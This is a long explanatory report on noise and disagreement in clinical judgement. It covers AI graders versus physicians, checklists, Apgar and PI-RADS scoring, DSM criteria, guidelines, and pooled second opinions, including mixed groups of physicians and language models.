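Several tests published in 2026 make a similar comparison for AI graders, the models that developers use to mark other models' answers. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians and an AI grader each made 1,296 judgements. The AI grader had a kappa of 0.86 with the physicians' majority vote. The physicians' average kappa was 0.81 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling any disagreement between those two. The comparison is reasonably fair because the AI and the physicians were both measured against a reference based on up to three opinions.

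The 0.81 was measured against a combined reference, so it is not comparable with the estimate of 0.36 for HealthBench, which is for pairs of individual physicians. A combined reference contains less noise, which makes anyone measured against it seem more reliable. The physicians also scored higher when checking calculations (0.96 out of 1) than when judging how well an answer had applied the evidence (0.80). In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 69% to 78% of judgements, depending on the aspect of the answer, and an AI grader agreed with them about as often.

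### Disagreement about an AI auditor

AI graders are attractive because physicians cannot read everything that medical AI writes. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one company's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. But people still have to check the AI graders, and those people may disagree with each other.

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems in the transcripts. Three academic urologists, working from the same guidelines and transcripts, decided which flags were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, which on the usual scale means a kappa between 0 and 0.40. The AI system's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgements it was compared with.

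The team behind the audit has since called it a pilot study. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) recommend training the human auditors, regularly checking how much they agree, and asking another reviewer to settle disagreements. They would also let auditors answer "indeterminate", because a transcript leaves out anything the doctor saw or thought but did not say. This would avoid some forced guesses, but auditors could still disagree about when to use the option, as the oncologists did with "insufficient information".

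Abou Mrad and colleagues propose treating disagreements differently depending on the criterion. When physicians disagree about a matter of fact, such as whether a note includes the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, reviewers should find out who is right. When the question is partly a matter of opinion, such as whether the note is complete enough, the developer should report the range of physicians' views and where the AI grader falls within it. They also propose reporting results separately for cases on which physicians agreed and cases on which they were divided. An AI that differs from a unanimous panel has probably made a mistake, but one that differs from two physicians out of three may match the third physician's rating.

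High overall agreement between AI graders and physicians can hide a dangerous pattern of errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI advice on children's health in which AI graders agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when asked for a pass or fail, the AI graders passed at least 89% of the answers the physicians considered unsafe.

A review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI graders found that 13 had no expert check and the rest used a median of three experts. If a company adjusts its grader to match three physicians who all fail to notice when a note lacks emergency instructions, the grader may miss the same omission in a million notes a week. If the company then keeps whichever version of its note-writing system gets the highest marks, the marks will not discourage the omission, and it may become more common.

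## Tests of checklists, scoring rubrics and diagnostic criteria

Checklists, scoring rubrics and diagnostic criteria are the oldest remedies for disagreement among clinicians. All three give clinicians the same written instructions, but each should reduce a different kind of noise. A checklist lists steps or diagnoses that a clinician might otherwise forget. A scoring rubric splits one judgement into parts and sets the number of points for each. Diagnostic criteria set the threshold for a diagnosis, such as how many symptoms a patient must have to be diagnosed with depression.

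| Tool | Noise it could reduce | Disagreement it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Occasion noise, when a busy doctor forgets a step; stable pattern noise, when a doctor never thinks of a certain disease | What the findings mean |
| Rubric | Stable pattern noise, when doctors weigh the same signs differently; some level noise | How many points each part deserves |
| Diagnostic criteria | Level noise, when doctors draw the line in different places | Whether the patient meets each criterion |

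A checklist, rubric or set of criteria can lead clinicians to agree on a wrong answer, so studies need to test agreement and accuracy separately. Studies of checklists have mostly measured accuracy, while studies of rubrics and criteria have mostly measured agreement.

### Diagnostic checklists

Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues reviewed 25 diagnostic checklists in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*. Fourteen studies had tested whether a checklist reduced errors. Seven found an improvement, six found none, and one had mixed results. Four of the five studies that compared clinicians before and after using a checklist reported an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials, which are a stronger design, did. Clinicians in a before-and-after study may do better because they get a second look at the case.

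In one of the successful trials, clinicians corrected 27% of their errors in reading electrocardiograms when they used a checklist and 4% when they did not. In the other, clinicians looking at X-rays with several abnormalities found 50% of them with a checklist and 42% without one.

Both of those checklists included concrete tasks, such as measuring the intervals on the tracing. Checklists with such tasks reduced errors in five of seven studies. Checklists meant to improve the doctor's thinking, for instance by listing alternative diagnoses or suggesting a pause to consider bias, reduced errors in four of ten. Some checklists did both. But Sibbald's team ran four of the five successful task studies, and three of those tested the same electrocardiogram checklist, so the evidence that concrete tasks work better is weaker than these counts suggest.

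*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled experiments on checklists and similar aids. Excluding three studies in which people had trained with the tool beforehand, the average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). With a gain of that size, an average clinician using an aid would be more accurate than about 58% of clinicians without one.

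An experiment with 90 medical students in Berlin shows why the content of a checklist matters. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, asked the students to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible causes. For each of these students, the list included the correct diagnosis in three cases and omitted it in three. The researchers had warned them that the list might be incomplete.

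| Help the students received | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10–100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instruction to write down and rank possible diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| The same instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| The same instruction and a list without it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The instruction alone made no clear difference. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested another general aid in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, using cases designed to provoke biased reasoning. Kämmer and colleagues count that trial among those that showed no substantial reduction in errors.

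The fall from 49% to 43% could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, the list raises accuracy overall as long as it includes the right diagnosis for more than about one patient in five, because accuracy rises by 26 percentage points when the right diagnosis is listed and falls by 6 when it is not. But the patients diagnosed less accurately would be those with the unusual diseases that a short list omits. Their doctors might also become more confident, since the students' confidence rose even when the list omitted the right diagnosis.

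Kämmer and colleagues did not report how often the students agreed with one another. If all the cases had been equally difficult, two students picked at random would both have been right 24% of the time without help and 56% of the time with a complete list. A complete list therefore probably reduced noise. With an incomplete list, 57% of answers were wrong, and agreement would depend on how often students chose the same wrong disease. Two students would have agreed 51% of the time if all the wrong answers had named the same listed disease, but only 18% of the time if they had all named different ones. An incomplete list could therefore increase both agreement and errors.

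### Why surgical checklists are a different case

Supporters of checklists often point to surgery. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a 2009 study of eight hospitals by Haynes and colleagues, who found fewer complications and a fall in the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist.

The surgical checklist has the team confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Everyone already agrees that these details should be right, but somebody might forget to check them. Two surgeons could complete every item and still disagree about whether the patient needed the operation.

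Haynes and colleagues also measured patient outcomes, not agreement between surgeons. The checklist may have made teams' actions more consistent, since a team that forgets antibiotics on busy days treats similar patients differently. But a fall in deaths is not evidence that the surgeons' judgements became more alike.

### The Apgar score

The best-known rubric in medicine is the Apgar score, which the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published in 1953 to describe a baby's condition just after birth. Staff give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, then add up the points. The table uses the definitions in MSD Manuals' *Apgar Score*, with invented scores from a midwife and a doctor assessing the same baby five minutes after birth.

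| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Midwife | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue or pale all over | Pink body, blue hands and feet | Pink all over | 1 | 1 |
| Heart rate | None | Under 100 a minute | Over 100 a minute | 2 | 2 |
| Response to touch or a tube in the nose | None | Grimace | Sneeze or cough | 1 | 1 |
| Muscle tone | Limp | Some bending of the limbs | Active | 1 | 2 |
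| Breathing | None | Slow or irregular | Good, crying | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 8 |

A score of 7 or more at five minutes counts as normal and a score of 4 to 6 as intermediate, so the two observers put the baby in different categories. The rubric removes one source of noise, because an observer who thinks breathing matters more than colour must give both the same weight, but observers can still disagree about what they see. Their totals can also match by chance. If the doctor had given 2 points for tone but 0 for the response to touch, and had agreed with the midwife about the rest, both would have reached 6 while disagreeing about two of the five signs.

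According to the MSD Manuals, the colour item may be a poorer guide to the outlook for babies who are not White. If observers all apply a colour description that doesn't suit a baby's dark skin, they may all give the same misleading score.

Apgar reported that independent scorers differed from the agreed score by one point at most, according to *Enhanced Monitoring of the Preterm Infant during Stabilization in the Delivery Room*. O'Donnell, Kamlin and colleagues (2006) later found much more disagreement in *Interobserver variability of the 5-minute Apgar score*. They showed ten-second videos of 30 newborns to 42 doctors and nurses, who scored only four signs because a monitor supplied the fifth, heart rate. Their scores varied widely on all four, whether the baby was very ill or fairly well, and no group of staff was clearly more consistent than the rest.

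The staff who attended the births scored the babies 2.4 points higher on average than the people watching the videos did. This difference doesn't show which group was right. Staff at a birth can touch the baby and have watched it for five minutes, but they may also score it generously after working to revive it.

A more recent study by Tuttle, Roberts and colleagues (2024), *Combining activity and grimace scores reflects perinatal stability*, found much better agreement. Seven senior specialists scored muscle tone and response to touch in videos of 78 babies born before 32 weeks. Their agreement on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.65 for tone and 0.72 for response. But Kendall's W measures whether raters put the babies in the same order, so it can miss level noise from a doctor who tends to score every baby low. The result is therefore compatible with the wide variation in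 the earlier study.

Despite this agreement, neither sign alone predicted how much help with breathing and circulation a baby would need. Adding the two scores gave a better prediction. Of the babies with a combined score of at least 2, 42% managed with no breathing support or only gentle air pressure through a mask, compared with 13% of those with lower scores.

A noisy score can still be informative. Ehrhardt, Behboodi and colleagues (2025), in *Five-Minute Apgar Scores and Its Prognostic Value for Mortality and Severe Morbidity*, studied very premature babies in 11 European countries. Of those who scored below 7 at five minutes, 36% died in hospital, compared with 7% of the others. The share of babies scoring below 7 ranged from 14% in Denmark to 31% in Sweden and 40% in Poland. Adjusting for differences between the babies changed some of these shares, but every country stayed in the same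 low, middle or high group. Much of the gap may be level noise between countries, although differences in care during the first five minutes could also contribute.

One cause of disagreement over Apgar scores is that the rules don't cover babies on breathing support. A ventilator can move a baby's chest regularly when the baby is making no effort to breathe, and one doctor may give 0 points for breathing where another gives 2. Rüdiger, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, tested a version of the score in which staff rate the baby's condition regardless of the support it is receiving, and record the support separately. In 1,855 premature babies, the two parts together predicted death around the time of birth better than either part alone.

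That is a test of prediction. *Comparison of the Combined versus Conventional Apgar Scores*, a later study of the same version, calls for research on whether observers agree when they use it. They should agree about the list of treatments, because treatments are recorded. But under the new rules observers must also judge whether muscle tone is "appropriate for gestational age", which the original score did not require.

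### Scales for reading scans

Radiologists use similar scales for scans. PI-RADS, the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System, has five categories for how strongly an MRI scan suggests significant prostate cancer, and rules for which features count in each part of the gland. Radiologists could instead give an overall impression from 1 to 5.

*The primacy of multiparametric MRI in men with suspected prostate cancer* summarises a 2013 study by Rosenkrantz and colleagues, in which three radiologists scored scans of 55 patients both ways. The table shows agreement between the two more experienced radiologists, measured by a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement.

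| Part of the prostate | Overall impression | First version of PI-RADS |
|---|---|---|
| Outer (peripheral) zone | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Inner (transition) zone | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Both zones | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The detailed rules did not increase agreement between these two radiologists overall, and they agreed less in the inner zone. The junior radiologist's agreement stayed about the same with one of them but fell from 0.50 to 0.34 with the other. Each extra rule gives readers another feature to interpret, so a more detailed scale can add disagreements as well as remove them. In HealthBench, too, the wording of the rubric had only a small effect on how much physicians disagreed.

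Radiologists have revised PI-RADS since then, but disagreement remains. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, experts using version 2.1 chose different categories for 47 of 200 scans (kappa 0.67). The second reading was lower in 85% of these discrepancies. Random errors alone would have made it lower in about half, so much of the disagreement looks like a consistent tendency for some readers to score higher than others, which they could discover by comparing their average scores.

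The same study followed 14 trainees, whose agreement with the experts' final category improved rapidly over their first 50 scans. This shows that people can learn to use the scale as the experts do, but not that the trainees became better at finding cancer, because the standard was the experts' opinion. A wider survey of practising readers, *An online national quality assessment survey of prostate MRI reading*, found a median kappa of 0.53. The readers with the lowest agreement all reported fewer than 600 cases a year, but some readers with equally few cases had very high agreement.

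Other studies have measured agreement before and after people learned a rule. *Improving prostate MRI quality assessment across diverse evaluators and institutional practice* tested a lecture on PI-QUAL, a scale that rates the technical quality of a prostate scan, not the suspicion of cancer. *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI* compared three ways of teaching people to measure a short section of the urethra. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, 211 participants judged whether thyroid tumours had grown into their capsule or blood vessels, before and after a lecture.

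| Judgement | Statistic | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a prostate scan | Percentage agreement | 58% | 73% |
| Length of part of the urethra | Intraclass correlation | 0.52–0.56 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Invasion by a thyroid tumour | Kappa | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The rows use different statistics, so they are not directly comparable, and practice may explain some of the gains. Still, teaching seems to have helped much more with measuring a length than with recognising invasion. A clear rule can settle where a measurement starts and stops, but participants who have learned the definition of invasion must still decide whether a few cells at the edge of a tumour meet it.

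Simplifying the rule can also improve agreement. *Prostate*, a study of 43 readers, tested a simpler way of dividing the gland into its base, middle and apex, and kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.57. Of these studies, only the one on the urethra also compared people's answers with an expert measurement. Agreement improved in that study, and the average error fell from 3.3 to about 2.2 millimetres.

### Psychiatric diagnosis before and after DSM-III

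Psychiatrists diagnose mainly from what patients say and do, and by the 1960s it was clear that their diagnoses often differed. Ward, Beck and colleagues (1962), in *The Psychiatric Nomenclature*, examined 40 cases in which two psychiatrists had interviewed the same patient and reached different diagnoses. The researchers attributed 25 of the disagreements to the classification, usually because its categories were unclear or overlapped. They attributed another 13 to differences in how the psychiatrists interviewed patients or weighed symptoms, and only two to patients who had given the two psychiatrists different accounts.

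If vague categories caused most of the disagreement, clearer ones should have reduced it. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual, which replaced short descriptions of each disorder with explicit criteria. Under the current edition, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with the person's life.

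Such criteria set the number of symptoms required for a diagnosis, but clinicians must still judge whether each symptom is present. Suppose a patient clearly has four of the symptoms and sleeps badly four or five nights a week. The sleep criterion requires poor sleep "nearly every day". Only clinicians who think four or five nights is enough will diagnose major depression. The category is also broad, since 227 combinations of the nine symptoms satisfy the rule.

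In the field trials of DSM-III, kappa for the group of disorders that included major depression was about 0.7 to 0.8. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reported a kappa of 0.28 for major depression. In these later trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between a few hours and two weeks apart, and neither knew the other's diagnosis.

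If two clinicians saw the same patients and each diagnosed major depression in a quarter of them, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on 73% of the patients, mostly because they agreed about who did not have it. When the first clinician diagnosed major depression, the second would do so only 46% of the time.

The DSM-III and DSM-5 trials used different methods, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.28 does not mean that psychiatrists became less consistent. In the DSM-III trials, many pairs of clinicians attended the same interview and so heard the same answers. In the DSM-5 trials, each clinician interviewed the patient separately in their usual way, and a patient might have felt better or mentioned different symptoms the second time. The criteria for major depression had hardly changed between the fourth and fifth editions, so new wording can't explain the low figure.

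Separate interviews more closely resemble a patient seeing a new doctor, but they measure more than noise, since the two clinicians may be judging different evidence. Differences in evidence cannot fully explain the disagreement, because kappa varied by diagnosis within the same trials. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Depression and anxiety share symptoms with each other and with ordinary distress, so their boundaries are probably harder to apply.

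Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the diagnoses were right, because there is no blood test or scan for major depression to compare them with. If the manual required six symptoms instead of five, clinicians might agree just as well while diagnosing fewer people, and kappa could not show which threshold was better for patients.

### Psychiatrists' assessments of work disability

Psychiatrists who assess whether someone can work must turn a diagnosis into a percentage, on which the person's benefit may depend. A 2017 review by Barth and colleagues found higher reliability in studies that used a standardised instrument, but it compared different studies. Kunz and colleagues (2019) tested one such approach directly in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*.

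In one study, psychiatrists were trained to hold a structured interview about what a claimant could still do at work, and to record the answers on a standard form. One psychiatrist interviewed each claimant, and others rated the same person from a video. All of them estimated the claimant's capacity for suitable work from 0% to 100%. In a second study, with other claimants, the psychiatrists received more intensive training.

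| | First study | Second study, more training |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 30 | 40 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Standard error of measurement | 24.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Pairs of ratings no more than 25 points apart | 62% | 74% |

Ratings of the same claimant were closer together in the second study than in the first, but the intraclass correlation hardly changed, probably because the claimants were more alike. Calculated from the published figures, the standard deviation of the claimants' true capacities seems to have been about 21 points in the first study and 17 in the second.

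Kunz and colleagues did not assign psychiatrists to the two kinds of training at random, so something else may have caused the improvement. Neither study had a comparison group that used ordinary interviews, so they do not show how much the structured interview helped. Even after structure and training, a quarter of the pairs in the second study were still more than 25 points apart, so a good deal of noise can remain. These psychiatrists also judged the same recorded interview. Their ratings would probably have differed more if each had interviewed the claimant separately, as in the DSM-5 trials.

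### Guidelines and Getting It Right First Time

A guideline goes further than diagnostic criteria by recommending what to do for a patient who meets them. In radiation oncology, Wahid and colleagues describe guidelines that define what to include when outlining a tumour, often with an atlas of example images. These could reduce level noise if some oncologists habitually draw larger outlines than others. They could also reduce pattern noise if oncologists differ in how they outline particular tumours. In the survey of German cancer centres, the centres largely agreed on the cases for which their guideline had strong evidence. The guideline may have contributed to this agreement, but the centres might have agreed because of the evidence alone.

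Dlugos and colleagues cite Getting It Right First Time as a success for guidelines because hospital stays became shorter and there were fewer inappropriate operations. The programme began in English orthopaedic surgery in 2012. A team led by the surgeon Tim Briggs visited hospitals and showed each one how its results compared with those of others.

Stays could have become shorter whether or not variation fell. Suppose three hospitals keep patients for an average of 4, 6 and 8 days after a hip replacement.

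| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average | Longest minus shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| After, if all discharge patients a day sooner | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| After, if the slower hospitals catch up | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The average stay falls by a day in both versions, but the differences between hospitals shrink only in the last row. Even a smaller difference between hospitals would be weak evidence that surgeons' judgements had become less noisy, because a hospital might shorten its stays by hiring physiotherapists to work at weekends while its surgeons still disagreed about who needed an operation.

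The improvements are also hard to attribute to the programme. It covered the whole country, leaving no similar group of English hospitals for comparison, and stays after joint replacement were already getting shorter. Fewer inappropriate operations would benefit patients, but the drop could mean that surgeons had corrected a shared tendency to operate too often, which would be a reduction in bias rather than noise. The programme could have tested whether noise fell by visiting a random half of the hospitals first and giving surgeons the same written cases before and after those visits.

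### The charge of "cookbook medicine"

Doctors who dislike guidelines sometimes call them "cookbook medicine", meaning that doctors who use them follow a recipe instead of thinking about the patient. Wahid and colleagues warn, more mildly, that strict adherence may constrain judgement in unusual cases. Some departures from a guideline are warranted variation, as when a patient understands the recommended treatment and doesn't want it. For other departures, it matters whether patients do better or worse as a result.

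Patients can do better when clinicians depart from a guideline, if the guideline is wrong. In the 2000s, several professional bodies recommended keeping the blood sugar of intensive-care patients within a low, narrow range, largely because of one promising trial. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR investigators, 2009) reported a larger test, which randomly assigned about 6,000 patients to tight control or a more relaxed target. Within 90 days, 27.5% of those under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. At those rates, if every unit had followed the earlier advice perfectly, their decisions would have been less noisy, but about 26 more of every 1,000 patients would have died than under the relaxed target.

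Following a guideline more strictly can improve care when the evidence behind it is good. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. They combined American medical records with data from randomised trials to estimate which patients gained most from treatment. Doctors often departed from the guideline, but their departures did not match any measurable difference in who would benefit. The team estimated that stricter adherence could prevent about 24% more strokes. The doctors may have known things about some patients that the records left out, but that knowledge would have to outweigh a substantial loss for the departures to help overall.

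Departures from a guideline may be more trustworthy when the doctor states a reason. Persell, Dolan and colleagues (2010), in *Frequency of Inappropriate Medical Exceptions to Quality Measures*, studied an American practice where doctors could record a medical reason for not giving a recommended treatment or test. Other doctors reviewed the reasons and judged about 94% of them appropriate. The reviewers did not examine whether the patients did better as a result, and they may have shared any mistaken beliefs their colleagues held. But a written reason still lets a hospital distinguish a deliberate exception from an oversight. If many doctors give the same reason, the guideline may need to change.

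## Tests of second opinions and pooled judgements

Pooling combines different clinicians' judgements of the same case, by averaging if they are numbers or by voting if they are diagnoses. It allows those judgements to differ, whereas checklists, rubrics and guidelines are meant to make clinicians judge alike. A second opinion is the smallest form of pooling, but it needs a rule for when the two doctors disagree.

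### The arithmetic of averaging and voting

Suppose doctors estimate the risks of many patients, and each doctor's errors have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the doctors' errors are unrelated, averaging n estimates divides the variance by n. With four doctors, the variance falls from 144 to 36 and the standard deviation from 12 to 6. Halving the standard deviation again, to 3, would take 16 doctors.

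Doctors learn from the same textbooks and often misjudge the same patients in the same direction. If their errors correlate at 0.3, 30% of the variance (43.2 of 144) is common to all of them, and averaging does not reduce it. Averaging four doctors' estimates reduces the other 100.8 to 25.2. The total variance is then 68.4, so the standard deviation falls only from 12 to about 8.3, and even averaging a thousand estimates would not bring it below 6.5. Averaging also does not remove a bias that affects every patient, so if all the doctors estimate 5 points too high, their average is 5 points too high as well.

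A majority vote can also be more accurate than a single reader. When three independent readers are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if each reader is right only 48% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 47% of the time.

Atypia was the hardest of the four categories in the B-Path study, and pathologists recognised 48% of the atypia slides. They chose a less serious category 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time. Voting can help a little because the errors went in both directions. If three pathologists read a slide and the middle diagnosis counts, the result is wrong only when at least two of them err in the same direction. At those rates, the middle diagnosis would be right 64% of the time if every slide were equally hard.

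Pooling also affects how often judgements agree. The table compares how often two randomly chosen readers agree on whether to recall a woman after a mammogram with how often two panels of five agree when each panel decides by majority.

| Readers who would recall her | Two readers agree | Two panels of five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 57% |
| 80% | 68% | 89% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% |

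Panels remove nearly all the noise when most readers already favour the same judgement, but they make little difference when readers are divided over a case.

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, tested the effect of pooling on 101 radiologists' readings of 155 mammograms. On 71 of the mammograms, two radiologists picked at random had at least a 40% chance of disagreeing. The share of cancers detected differed by an average of 13 percentage points between two radiologists, but by 6 points between two panels of five. Panels of dermatologists assessing skin lesions showed a similar improvement. Kurvers and colleagues warn that when experts do worse than chance, pooling makes their decisions more consistent but less accurate.

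A 2016 study by Kurvers and others, described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, examined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. It found that groups could outperform their best member only if the members were similarly accurate. For example, if three doctors judge independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is correct in 79% of cases. That is better than their average of 70%, but worse than relying on the best doctor alone.

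*Combining independent decisions*, a study of spinal images, found the same pattern. It recommends pooling judgements when a hospital has never tested its readers and so doesn't know who is best, because the group still beats the average reader.

### Twelve ways to get a second opinion

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used the B-Path readings to simulate second opinions on breast biopsies. They took every ordered trio of pathologists who had read the same slide, more than five million combinations in all. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis was final. If they disagreed, the third decided between them, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis was used. They compared 12 rules for when to ask for a second opinion, four of which appear below alongside the result for a single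 reading.

| Slides that got a second opinion | Diagnoses that differed from the expert panel's |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Those first called invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those for which the first pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required one | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, using only pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week | 14.3% |

The advantage in the last row comes partly from experience, because those busier pathologists disagreed with the panel on only 21.5% of slides when they worked alone.

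About two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of these policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. In the simulation, this requirement was the only rule without a clear benefit, because pathologists already agree about most invasive cancers. A rule that also covered atypia and DCIS reduced overcalls of benign slides from 12.9% to 6.0%. But it can't help a woman if the first pathologist mistakes her atypia for benign tissue, because nobody looks at her slide again.

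Second opinions reduced noise. Two pathologists working alone agreed on 70.4% of slides, while two diagnoses that each included second opinions agreed on 79.3%. Disagreement remained greatest for atypia, where the error rate fell from 52.2% but stayed above 34% under every rule for using second opinions.

If every slide gets a second reading and about 30% need a third, 100 slides take about 230 readings. The 130 extra readings prevent between six and seven errors, or about one for every 20 extra readings. An ordinary laboratory sees fewer difficult slides than the test contained, so it would probably need more extra readings to prevent each error.

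*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* applied the same method to moles and melanomas. Errors were least common when every lesion had a second opinion and all readers had specialist training in skin pathology.

### Groups of physicians and language models

A doctor with a feverish patient has thousands of possible diagnoses to consider, whereas a pathologist chooses from a few categories. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, tested pooling on 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students practise diagnosis. The 2,069 users had worked alone, each entering one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood.

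The researchers combined the lists by giving one point to each user's first diagnosis, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third, then adding up the points for each diagnosis. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases, groups of two in about 75%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Individual specialists scored 66.3% on cases from their own field, while pairs of doctors from other fields scored 77.7% on those cases.

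This scoring favours groups, because a group's list usually contained three diagnoses, while a user could enter only one. But groups of nine were 19.7 percentage points ahead of individuals even when each user contributed one diagnosis and only the group's top answer counted. Nearly 80% of the users were students or doctors in training, so the results are weaker evidence about experienced doctors. A single researcher judged whether each answer matched the correct diagnosis, and in a trial run the agreement between two researchers was only 0.70 (kappa).

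Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, replaced that manual step with software that matches different names for the same disease. They combined physicians' answers to 2,133 cases from the same platform with answers from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, and groups that included both physicians and models did best.

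Mixed groups did well because physicians and models made different mistakes. The most accurate model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual physician had included it in about 30% of those. The models' wrong answers matched one another more often than they matched physicians' wrong answers, so adding another model brought less new information than its accuracy would suggest.

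These models are now several generations old. Physicians added least to the best model in the study, so they may add less to current ones. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit for ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may have left out the common, straightforward cases that doctors usually get right. No physician in the study saw the combined list or had to decide whether to trust it.

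### Why opinions should come before discussion

In all these studies, the researchers combined judgements that people had made alone. Kahneman pointed out that in a hospital case conference, the person who presents the patient gives the others an opinion to agree with.

Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time, but the second and third each go along with the first speaker in half of cases. The majority is then right 82.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% if they judge independently, and the three are unanimous in 72% of cases instead of 52%. The discussion removes most of the benefit of having three doctors and makes the group look more certain.

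Seniority could have the same effect if junior doctors keep their doubts to themselves. In *Team dynamics and clinician's experience influence decision-making during Upper-GI multidisciplinary team meetings*, Luijten, Westerman and colleagues (2022) studied meetings on cancers of the oesophagus and stomach and concluded that team dynamics and clinicians' experience both affect the decisions.

It is fairly easy to collect clinicians' opinions before they discuss a case. Denvir, Pell and colleagues (2006), in *Variations in clinical decision-making between cardiologists and cardiac surgeons*, had 53 clinicians vote anonymously on the treatment of six heart patients before an open discussion. In *Comparison of Heart Team vs Interventional Cardiologist Recommendations*, three specialists reviewed each patient separately online, and agreement between any two of them normally decided the recommendation.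 Unresolved cases went to a meeting of seven people, who discussed the case and then voted independently.

Discussion can still be useful, since one doctor may have noticed something on a scan that the others missed. If the doctors vote before they talk, their disagreements are on record and the group knows what to discuss.

### When two conferences judge the same patient

Two conferences often reach different decisions about the same patient, which suggests that conferences don't remove most of the noise. *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations* (Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues, 2020) compares the decisions of tumour boards at 11 Dutch hospitals on the same ten lung cancer patients. Each board received the patients' records and scans and discussed them in its weekly meetings. On average, two boards agreed on the stage of the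 cancer for 63.5% of patients and on the treatment for 57.3%. Boards that agreed on the stage sometimes still recommended different treatments.

The researchers had chosen difficult patients, so boards would agree more often in an ordinary week. The study also doesn't show whether boards are more consistent than individual doctors, because nobody recorded the members' own opinions first. But the table of panels suggests why pooling judgements within a hospital may not be enough. Five colleagues may share habits that would vary among five doctors drawn from across the country. If so, their shared bias becomes noise between hospitals, as it did with the Vermont doctors who all favoured tonsillectomy.

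Conferences in other fields also vary in how well they agree. *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion* reports a study by Walsh and others in which seven conferences diagnosed 70 patients with scarring or inflammation of the lungs. The overall kappa was 0.50, but kappas for individual diagnoses ranged from 0.29 for hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic lung disease, to about 0.7 for two other conditions. *The Utility of the SYNTAX Score II and SYNTAX Score 2020* cites kappas of 0.58 from one study and 0.82 from a trial for teams choosing between heart surgery and stents.

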